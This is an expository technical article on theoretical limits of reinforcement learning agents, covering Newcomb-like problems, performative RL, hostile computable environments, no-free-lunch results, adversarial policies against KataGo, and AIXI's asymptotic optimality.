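Bell and colleagues' theorems cover value-based, model-free agents, though their abstract's statement that in some environments "a reinforcement learning agent cannot converge to any optimal policy" could be read as a claim about all agents. The researchers name policy-gradient and model-based agents as subjects for further work. No such theorem could hold for every agent in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that always one-boxes follows an optimal policy from the first round.

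A *policy-gradient* agent needs no estimates of action values. It adjusts the parameters of its policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Whether this helps in Newcomb's problem is easy to calculate, although the calculation is not in Bell and colleagues' paper. Let θ be the policy's only parameter and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as θ rises. The policy earns 5 + 5p, and its true gradient is

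5p(1 − p).

This is positive, so the agent ought to raise θ. The usual method estimates the gradient from samples. It multiplies each reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, which is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. On average, this gives

p · 10p · (1 − p) + (1 − p)(5 + 10p)(−p) = −5p(1 − p).

The estimate has the right size but the wrong sign. At p = 1/2, for instance, the true gradient is 1.25, but the agent's estimate averages −1.25. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't change its average, so the agent learns to two-box.

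The standard formula treats the reward for each action as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, raising p also raises the reward for both actions, because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. This effect adds 10p(1 − p) to the formula's −5p(1 − p), giving the correct gradient of 5p(1 − p). *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) identifies the same missing term in a simulation where an agent decides how often to approve applicants and the population responds.

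The standard policy-gradient agent does well in Death in Damascus, however. The sampled gradient averages 10p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and the true gradient is twice that. Both are 0 at p = 1/2 and push p towards 1/2 from either side, so with small enough steps the agent learns to mix evenly. Of these two problems, the standard policy-gradient agent fails only on Newcomb's problem, while ε-greedy agents fail on both.

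A model-based agent can go wrong in the same way if its model predicts rewards from states and actions alone. An accurate model of this kind predicts a reward 5 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing, whatever the agent's current policy. To avoid this, the model would also need the policy as an input. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on agents that learn to predict the return of a whole policy, which in principle avoids the problem, but they caution that this work has not yet been shown to be practical.

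### Comparing whole policies

A simple agent can solve Newcomb's problem if it compares policies instead of actions. Suppose it one-boxes for 100 rounds and then two-boxes for 100 rounds. It earns 10 per round in the first block and 5 in the second, so it one-boxes from then on. If it had tossed a coin before each of the 200 rounds instead, the predictor would have seen p = 1/2 throughout. One-boxing would have averaged 5 and two-boxing 10, so the agent would have concluded that two-boxing was better, even though it took each action about as often as before.

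The comparison must include the right policies. In Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, so the agent must also try mixtures of the two. Each trial must also last long enough for the environment to respond. A car company that tests careful driving for a single day will learn little about how other drivers will treat a car known to be careful.

Researchers also study this problem as *performative reinforcement learning*, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in a 2022 paper of that name. They analyse repeated retraining, where each newly deployed policy is the best one for the environment that the previous policy produced. Under suitable conditions, and with a regularizing term that keeps each retraining step from overreacting, this converges to a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best for the environment it produces. Without the regularizer,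 a stable policy in a one-state task is the same as a strongly ratifiable one. In Newcomb's problem, retraining leads to two-boxing and stays there.

In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for policy gradients in a class of games with several agents. When each agent follows its own ordinary gradient, the group approaches an approximately stable equilibrium, which may not be the best outcome.

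By contrast, Chen and Huang (2025) prove in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can reach the optimum. Their algorithm shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and measures what each shifted policy earns in the environment it produces. It uses the difference between the two returns to estimate the true gradient. In Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability p + δ earns 10δ more than one that does so with probability p − δ.

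The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly, that the agent visit every state often enough, and that the bonus for randomness be large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds. The number of policy evaluations the algorithm needs to come within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. This optimum includes the bonus, so the guaranteed policy may fall short of always one-boxing. If the bonus has weight λ, the optimal policy one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)), which is about 0.73 at λ = 5.

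Another approach is to add the missing term to the gradient. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the policy gradient theorem that includes the environment's response, and build an algorithm on it. The failure therefore comes from omitting that response from the gradient formula, not from adjusting a policy directly.

### Environments that simulate the agent

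An environment may respond to more than the agent's current probabilities. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies *extended environments*, which can run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. The environment can give the copy any history, even one the real agent would never produce.

In the Tempting Button task, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. The reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment determines what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives a reward of −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

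Alexander and colleagues ran four standard agents for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.449, DQN −0.467, A2C −0.498 and PPO −0.242. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods, so the results fit the calculation for Newcomb's problem. When a button is visible, pushing always gives 2 more reward than not pushing, and the sampled gradient leaves out the reduction in reward that this policy causes on the other turns. PPO's score is what an agent would average if it pushed about 74% of the time.

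Alexander and colleagues say an agent seems unable to discover the pattern unless it thinks about its own hypothetical behaviour. That seems too strong for this task. An agent that didn't push for 1,000 turns, then pushed for 1,000 and compared its earnings, would find the better policy without introspection, as long as the simulated copy followed the same schedule.

Other extended environments depend on behaviour that the agent never displays. One of the paper's proofs compares an agent that always takes action a with a second agent that differs only after a history in which it has taken action b. Neither agent takes b at that point, so the history never occurs and the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can feed that history to a copy of the agent and reward one agent but not the other.

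Alexander and colleagues propose a design change for such cases, which they call a *reality check*. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If it finds one it wouldn't have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. This never affects its behaviour in an ordinary environment, but makes a copy with an impossible history very predictable. The researchers tested DQN and PPO, with and without the change, on two tasks that combined balancing a pole on a cart with a reward rule based on simulation. One rule penalized the agent for acting differently from a copy that had received no rewards, and the other for acting differently from a copy with half its learning rate. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check significantly improved both agents on both tasks. It shouldn't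 help with the Tempting Button, because the simulated history there differs only in the latest observation and so contains no action that the agent wouldn't have taken.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, suggest giving the agent the missing information directly. They imagine a computer game that trains its characters to ignore certain players by penalizing a character for acting differently than it would if the player were absent. Their modified agent first works out what it would do if the player were absent, then adds the answer to its observation, so that it can observe a property of its policy that was previously hidden. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiments.

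### Infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an *infra-Bayesian* agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximizes its average reward over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*. It chooses the policy whose worst expected reward over that set is highest.

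In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor's accuracy varies from 50% (guessing) to 100%. One-boxing is the best policy above 55% accuracy and two-boxing is the best below it, and the agent chose the best policy in each case. The same approach also produced optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus.

But the researchers gave the agent the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it had nothing to learn. It calculated the value of a range of policies, accounting for how each would affect the prediction, and picked the one with the highest value. An agent that knew the rules and maximized ordinary expected reward over the same policies would make the same choice, so the success seems to come from comparing policies, not from planning for the worst case. The abstract claims an advantage over "classical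 decision theory agents", but the paper grants that an agent following evidential decision theory, one of the two classical theories it considers, would also one-box.

The agent did learn in another experiment, the *trap bandit*, where the environment does not respond to the policy. One of the two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds possible but assigned them no probabilities. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were either greedy or used *Thompson sampling*, which draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one.

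| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
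| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy agent. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, a loss of 0.4 for each pull of the worse arm in a safe world, and an expected loss of 9.6 for each pull of the trapped arm. If these values are right, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in safe worlds.

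An inaccurate prior could also have protected the Bayesian agents. On the same figures, the trap lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10. A greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore still avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%, but the agents that failed gave it only 1%.

In a third experiment, the agent knew only that one arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent had a prior that put all its weight on one extreme combination of chances, and some of these priors gave the first arm the higher chance of reward. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled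 the second arm.

They describe the work as a proof of concept. The agent handles only tasks with a single state, finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. They have not yet shown that it can learn how an unfamiliar predictor responds to its policy.

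## Does every agent fail on some task?

Every agent whose policy a computer program can carry out fails on some task, whatever its design. Someone who knows exactly how such an agent works can build an environment where it never earns any reward, although another agent would earn the maximum at every step. This task is built around one agent, whereas a Newcomblike task responds to every agent by the same rule, and some agents do well on it.

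### An environment that contains the agent's program

The proof by Lattimore and Hutter takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent can go up or down at each step, and a program computes its choice from the history without using any randomness. The hostile environment repeats three steps:

1. Run the agent's program on the history so far to find the action it gives.
2. Receive the action actually taken.
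3. Return a reward of 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ.

This environment is computable, because it only has to run the agent's program and compare the output with the action taken. The agent always takes the action its own program gives, so its reward is always 0. An agent that always did the opposite would get 1 each time, so the optimal value is 1 at every step. The average shortfall is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

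Learning doesn't help the agent avoid failing, because the agent's program includes its learning rule. The environment runs that program on the same history and so reproduces whatever the agent has learned.

For example, a "win-stay" agent starts by going up, then repeats its last action after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0. In its hostile environment, it always gets 0, so it alternates between up and down forever. A "win-shift" agent also starts by going up, but it switches after a 1 and repeats after a 0. In its own hostile environment, it always gets 0, so it keeps going up forever.

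| Agent | Rewards in the environment hostile to win-stay | Rewards in the environment hostile to win-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | Always 0 | 0 once, then always 1 |
| Win-shift | 0 once, then always 1 | Always 0 |
| Always down | 1 and 0 in turn | Always 1 |

Each agent solves the other's hostile task after a single mistake. So the theorem shows that no computable agent is an all-round agent, but it doesn't provide a task that defeats every agent. The environment runs the same stored program whichever agent is acting, which makes it different from a Newcomblike predictor. Its rewards depend only on the history, as in any ordinary environment.

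Lattimore and Hutter say that this part of their work has no real new ideas, and they credit the method to Shane Legg. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that try to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, he constructs a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every position, by making each symbol the opposite of what the program predicts from the symbols before it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns. Legg's argument shows that no computable predictor is universally reliable. A theoretical predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s learns every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out.

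### Choosing at random

An agent that tosses coins can avoid earning 0 because the environment cannot predict the tosses, though it can still compute their probabilities. Legg notes that a sequence can always continue with the symbol that a randomized predictor is less likely to guess, which limits the predictor's success rate to about one half.

The same idea works with rewards. Suppose the environment calculates how likely the agent is to take each action and gives a reward of 1 only for the least likely one. If there are two actions, the smaller probability is at most 1/2, so the agent earns at most 1/2 per step on average. An agent that goes up with probability 0.7 earns 0.3, and one that tosses a fair coin earns 1/2. With ten actions the limit is 1/10, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be larger than 1/10. The optimum is still 1 per step, since another agent could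 take the rewarded action every time.

It matters that the environment rewards only one of the ten actions. If it rewarded every action except the one the agent is most likely to choose, an agent that chose evenly among all ten would earn 9/10 on average.

This argument assumes that the agent's probabilities are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them as precisely as needed. They are computable if the agent is a program that uses fair coin tosses and is certain to choose an action eventually. The environment can run the agent on longer and longer sequences of tosses until the ones that lead to a choice account for nearly all the probability. It may be unable to determine which of two nearly equal probabilities is lower, but estimates are enough. If it calculates each to within 0.001 and rewards the action with the lower estimate, that action's true probability is at most 0.501.

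This seems to answer a question that Lattimore and Hutter left open, whether a computable policy that uses randomness can be weakly asymptotically optimal. They wrote, "we feel this is unlikely". In the environment just described, such a policy has a value of at most 0.501 after every history, while the optimum is 1. Its average shortfall is always at least 0.499, so it is not weakly asymptotically optimal. This calculation slightly extends Legg's remark, but it appears in neither paper.

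Randomness often protects ordinary software even less, because many programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the seed is fixed, the agent is deterministic, and an environment with a copy of the generator can hold it to 0.

The argument does not cover agents whose policies no program can compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under a condition on the discounting, some weakly asymptotically optimal policy is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can make repeated guesses at each action that eventually settle on the right one. A hostile environment can't rely on these guesses to predict the next action, because it has to give each reward immediately and the guess may change later.

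The thesis also describes a machine designed to contradict a prediction about itself. It queries an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, about which of its two outputs is more likely, and then produces the other one. The oracle can be consistent only if it chooses its answer by a fair coin toss, so the machine produces each output half the time.

### How complex must a successful agent be?

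The hostile environment's program is the agent's program plus a few instructions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it, and that of a program is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way. Legg proved that a sequence at most a fixed number of bits more complex than a predictor can defeat it.

Lattimore and Hutter find it somewhat reassuring that their environment is roughly as complex as the policy that fails in it. They see this failure as a problem if the world is adversarial, which it generally doesn't appear to be. They note a possible exception when the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could become more and more complex in an arms race without limit.

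Every agent fails on some task no more complex than the agent, but a much simpler task can be enough. For example, a memoryless policy fails the T-maze, which can be written in a few lines of code, even if the policy is stored in a network with a billion weights.

Legg used the hostile sequence to work out how complex a good predictor has to be. In his paper, a predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any single sequence that a program can generate, some predictor learns it, because a predictor can contain that program. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated the beginning.

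A single predictor that learns *every* sequence of complexity at most n must itself be complex if n is large. Suppose p is such a predictor. The sequence that contradicts p can't be one that p learns, so the sequence's complexity is greater than n. That complexity is also at most the complexity of p plus a constant c, so the complexity of p is greater than n − c.

A predictor only slightly larger than this is enough. Of the finitely many programs of length n or less, some number h generate infinite sequences, and Legg's predictor has h written into it. To predict the next symbol, it runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, picks one whose output matches the symbols seen so far, and copies its next symbol. Eventually only the h programs that generate infinite sequences produce enough output, and the predictor stops making mistakes. For n = 1,000, storing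 h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds a constant number of bits.

No general method can calculate h, because no program can decide in every case whether another program will keep producing output. Legg also proves that, beyond some value of n, a given formal system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences, even though such predictors exist. He puts the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of the system. He argues that the results extend to reinforcement learning, because an agent must predict which actions will bring rewards.

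These results may matter less in practice than they first appear to. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which, from some point on, a program can produce the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps. The predictor tries all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so it is simple but impractically slow. The sequence constructed to defeat it must take longer to compute, since otherwise the predictor would learn it. The hard sequences are therefore ones that no real machine could generate for long. A predictor with enough of an advantage in computing power over its environment can avoid this failure. Even then, a reinforcement learning agent could still make irreversible mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of two doors.

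Restricting the tasks also helps an agent avoid failure. Lattimore and Hutter describe a randomized agent that is computable for certain smaller classes of environments, including MDPs with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. With the usual kind of discounting, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal within such a class, and the environments where it fails lie outside the class.

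### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready reached a similar conclusion without any assumption about computability in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They studied search methods that evaluate an unknown function at one point at a time, never repeating a point, where the numbers of points and possible values are finite. All such methods have the same average performance across all possible functions, weighted equally, by any measure that depends only on the values found.

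The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, and two values, 0 and 1. Four functions map the points to the values, and the goal is to find a point whose value is 1.

| Value at a | Value at b | Looks needed, starting at a | Looks needed, starting at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never finds a 1 | Never finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever point the search checks first, it finds a 1 on the first look for two of the functions, on the second look for one, and never for the fourth. Choosing the first point by a coin toss gives the same averages.

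Of the two functions with a 1 at a, one has a 1 at b and the other has a 0, so the value at a doesn't help predict the value at b. The same is true for larger sets of points when all functions count equally, so a method can't improve its average by using the values it has seen to decide where to look next.

With only one look, the method that starts at *a* fails on the second function in the table, and the method that starts at *b* fails on the third. Each method fails on a task that the other solves. Both also fail on the first function, but only because it has no 1 to find.

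A similar calculation works for reinforcement learning. Suppose a separate fair coin toss fixes the reward, 0 or 1, for each possible sequence of actions. Every new action makes a new sequence, so past rewards give no information about the next one, and every agent averages a reward of 1/2 per step.

The equality depends on how the functions are weighted. If the two functions with a 1 at a each get 40% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, starting at a finds a 1 on the first look 80% of the time, compared with 50% for starting at b. Some unequal weightings still preserve the equality. If the second and third functions get half the weight each, both methods find a 1 on the first look half the time, as with the two doors.

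The usual reply is that real tasks are not spread uniformly over all possible functions. There are 2^100 functions from 100 points to {0, 1}, and programs of 80 bits or less can generate fewer than one in 500,000 of them. A uniform average is therefore mostly over functions with almost no pattern to learn. In real tasks, similar situations often call for similar actions, so an agent that generalizes between them has an advantage.

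This reply is right about the uniform average, but it doesn't establish which agent is better, because an uneven spread of tasks can favour starting at b just as easily as starting at a. To show that one agent is better, we need to know more about the tasks it will face than that they are not uniform. Wolpert and Macready themselves stressed that a method needs to match the problems it is used on.

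The reply also doesn't affect the proof about hostile environments, which doesn't use an average. Every computable agent has a hostile environment that is also computable, and so has a pattern. But an uneven weighting can change how much failing in that environment matters. A common choice gives an environment of complexity K a weight of about 2^(−K). If the agent's complexity is a million bits, the proof guarantees only that its hostile environment has a weight of at least about 2^(−1,000,000). If the weight is that small, failing there has almost no effect on the agent's average.

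### Opponents trained to beat one Go program

The world is sometimes adversarial, as in board games. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. In July 2026 it lost 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who had a two-stone handicap in his favour (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (*World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, International Business Times).

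However, bad players can beat KataGo on even terms if they train specifically against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries couldn't read KataGo's network weights, but they could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, much as the hostile environment runs the agent's program.

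The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. They then patched KataGo with a hard-coded rule that blocked this adversary's strategy, and trained a second adversary, which exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when the patched KataGo searched 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even with 10 million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games to it.

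Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so beating them is an easy task that KataGo fails.

The theorem about hostile environments doesn't explain these losses. Go is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, so there is a perfect policy that would get at least the best result the rules guarantee, whatever the opponent did. Calculating that policy is far beyond any computer, so Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weaknesses. Their experiments showed that finding one took little computation, and that it was severe enough for a poor player to win by exploiting it.

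Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained adversaries against each defended program.

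| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 512 | 91%, with a new kind of attack |
| The same program | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on further examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42%, for the last adversary in the series |
| The same program | 512 | 81%, for a separately trained adversary |
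| The same program | 4,096 | 4%, for that separate adversary |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original ring attack had won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits before the defences were added. Defending against a known adversary also took little computation, and the program trained for nine rounds won nearly all its games against the earlier adversaries when it used enough search. But the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat.

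Each retrained program had a new opponent that could beat it, as we would expect if the theorem applied to Go. But most of the effective attacks were variations on the same ring attack, which suggests a weakness in how these programs learn rather than a limit on every possible player. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses, are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is either self-play training, where a program may never meet an opponent that exposes the mistake, or deep learning more generally.

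They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an adversary tries to exploit it. Continued learning would not protect a program from the theorem's hostile environment, because that environment can run the program's learning rule too. It could still help in Go, because all these adversaries trained against programs that had stopped learning.

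## Can one agent learn to do well in every environment, given unlimited time?

No computable agent does well in every environment, but theorists have asked whether ideal agents with unlimited computing power could. A published proof appeared to rule this out under the stricter of two standards, but researchers later noticed that it covered only agents that never choose at random.

### AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent

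The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, including random ones whose probabilities a program can calculate. Before acting, it gives each environment ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, so simpler environments start with more. After each step, AIXI multiplies every weight by the probability of the latest observation and reward in that environment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It follows the policy π that maximizes the weighted average

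Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the current weight of ν and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν. The average takes account of what the agent would learn along the way, so AIXI explores when it expects the information to repay the cost.

*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not computable even in the limit, although a version within any fixed margin ε of the optimum is computable in the limit.

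To judge such agents, let d_t be the agent's shortfall at step t: the highest value that any policy could have from that point on, minus the value of the agent's own policy. Both values depend on the history so far, and theorists rescale the remaining discount weights at every step. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* over a class of environments if, in every one of them,

d_t → 0 as t → ∞.

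It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of them,

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)/n → 0 as n → ∞.

If the agent or the environment is random, this must happen with probability 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an agent that meets the weaker standard but not the strong one. One arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0, and the other always gives a reward of 1. The agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its shortfall at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ, so it doesn't meet the strong standard. But the bad pulls become so rare that its average shortfall goes to 0, which meets the weaker standard.

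### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that it isn't, and extended the result to Bayesian agents with any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* has a small example of how this happens. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

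At step 0, action 1 already gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. If the agent tries it and returns to action 0 after a failure, the expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. Never trying is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward of 1 is then only 1/103. Another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. Taking action 0 reveals nothing about action 1, so the calculation is the same at every later step and the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent will keep getting 1/2 per step when it could get 1.

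The same bound applies to a failure at any step from 9 onwards, not just step 100. The best Bayesian policy never tries again after such a failure, so it makes only finitely many tries. In some environments, action 1 starts to bring higher reward only after the last try, and in those the policy's average shortfall tends to 1/2.

The agent calculates correctly but fails because it maximizes discounted reward under its own beliefs, and under those beliefs exploring further would lose more reward than it gains. This doesn't prevent success in some narrower classes of environments. For example, Leike and Hutter note that in MDPs where the agent can always return to any state, the Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon also grows without limit.

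### Priors that make AIXI act badly

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of the ones it avoids. A false belief about an avoided action can therefore last forever. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy they choose.

Adding one environment to AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments can make AIXI follow a chosen policy. The added environment behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Suppose this environment gets 91% of the weight and the ordinary mixture gets 9%. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09. Following the policy is worth whatever the ordinary mixture predicts, so AIXI follows it as long as that value is above 0.1. While it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so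 their weights never change and AIXI never learns that deviating would not be punished.

When AIXI is rewarded for predicting each bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm that sometimes gives a reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this failure in the prediction task, because the punishment it expects for deviating from the policy would come after that reward.

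Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

This also undermines several ways of calling AIXI optimal. One measure of intelligence is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but if the two priors differ, it can score arbitrarily close to the bottom. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the top under some prior. For an agent with a finite lifetime, some prior makes every policy exactly optimal. The environments in that prior in effect scramble the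 agent's actions with a random key as long as the agent's life, so no action looks better than another in advance.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but every policy is Pareto optimal. Any rival to a given policy acts differently from it after some history. One environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. This environment is computable even if neither policy is, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment, however well it does in others.

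Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that weak asymptotic optimality was the only standard left that was neither trivial nor impossible to meet. They listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing Lattimore and Hutter.

### A reward behind a long run of "down"

The proof behind that entry uses two environments and two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, so the best policy always goes up and has a value of 1/2. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps account for about a quarter of the discount weight.

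Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Whenever it is about to go down 29 times in a row, its value in the first environment is at most 0.374, because it will earn nothing for those 29 steps. Its shortfall has to go to 0, so after some step T it never goes down 29 times in a row again.

The second environment is the same, except that if the agent goes down 29 times in a row after step T, every later move down earns a reward of 1. The agent never does this, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment, and its value is never above 1/2. A policy that goes down at every step from now on has a value of at least 0.747. The agent therefore falls short by at least 0.247 at every step after T, which contradicts the assumption that it was strongly asymptotically optimal.

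The proof works for every computable discount function if the run lengths are changed. An agent may miss the reward if it stops making long runs, but it keeps losing reward if it continues making them. This is again a "no all-round agent" result, because the second environment depends on T, which depends on the agent, and a policy that always goes down would solve that environment.

Although Lattimore and Hutter's abstract refers to all agents, their paper defines a policy as a function that gives exactly one action for each history. In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that the question was still open for agents that choose actions at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter answered it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) with a randomized agent that succeeds.

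### Exploring forever, but ever more rarely

A deterministic agent in the first environment produces one fixed sequence of actions, so its value just before a long run already includes the full loss from that run. A randomized agent's value is an average over what it might do next. If a long run is very unlikely at any given moment, it hardly lowers this average, even if such runs keep happening forever.

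Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The probability goes to 0, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps. If the agent makes each choice independently, it explores infinitely often with probability 1. If the probability were 1/t² instead, the expected total would be only about 1.6, and the agent would eventually stop exploring.

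An agent can explore infinitely often and still miss a reward that takes 29 consecutive downs to reach. If it goes down with probability 1/t at each step t, the probability of a full run of 29 downs starting at step t is about 1/t^29, so such runs eventually stop occurring. The agent could instead commit to a full run with probability 1/t at each step. The runs would then never stop occurring, but each time the agent committed to one, its shortfall would jump to about 1/8.

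The agent has to decide afresh at every step whether to go down, and the probability that it does must shrink slowly enough. For this pair of environments, t^(−1/29) would work. A full run then has a probability of about 1/t, so runs keep happening until one unlocks the reward. The probability of going down at any one step still goes to 0, and so does the shortfall in the first environment. But this per-step probability falls so slowly that it reaches 1/10 only at step 10^29.

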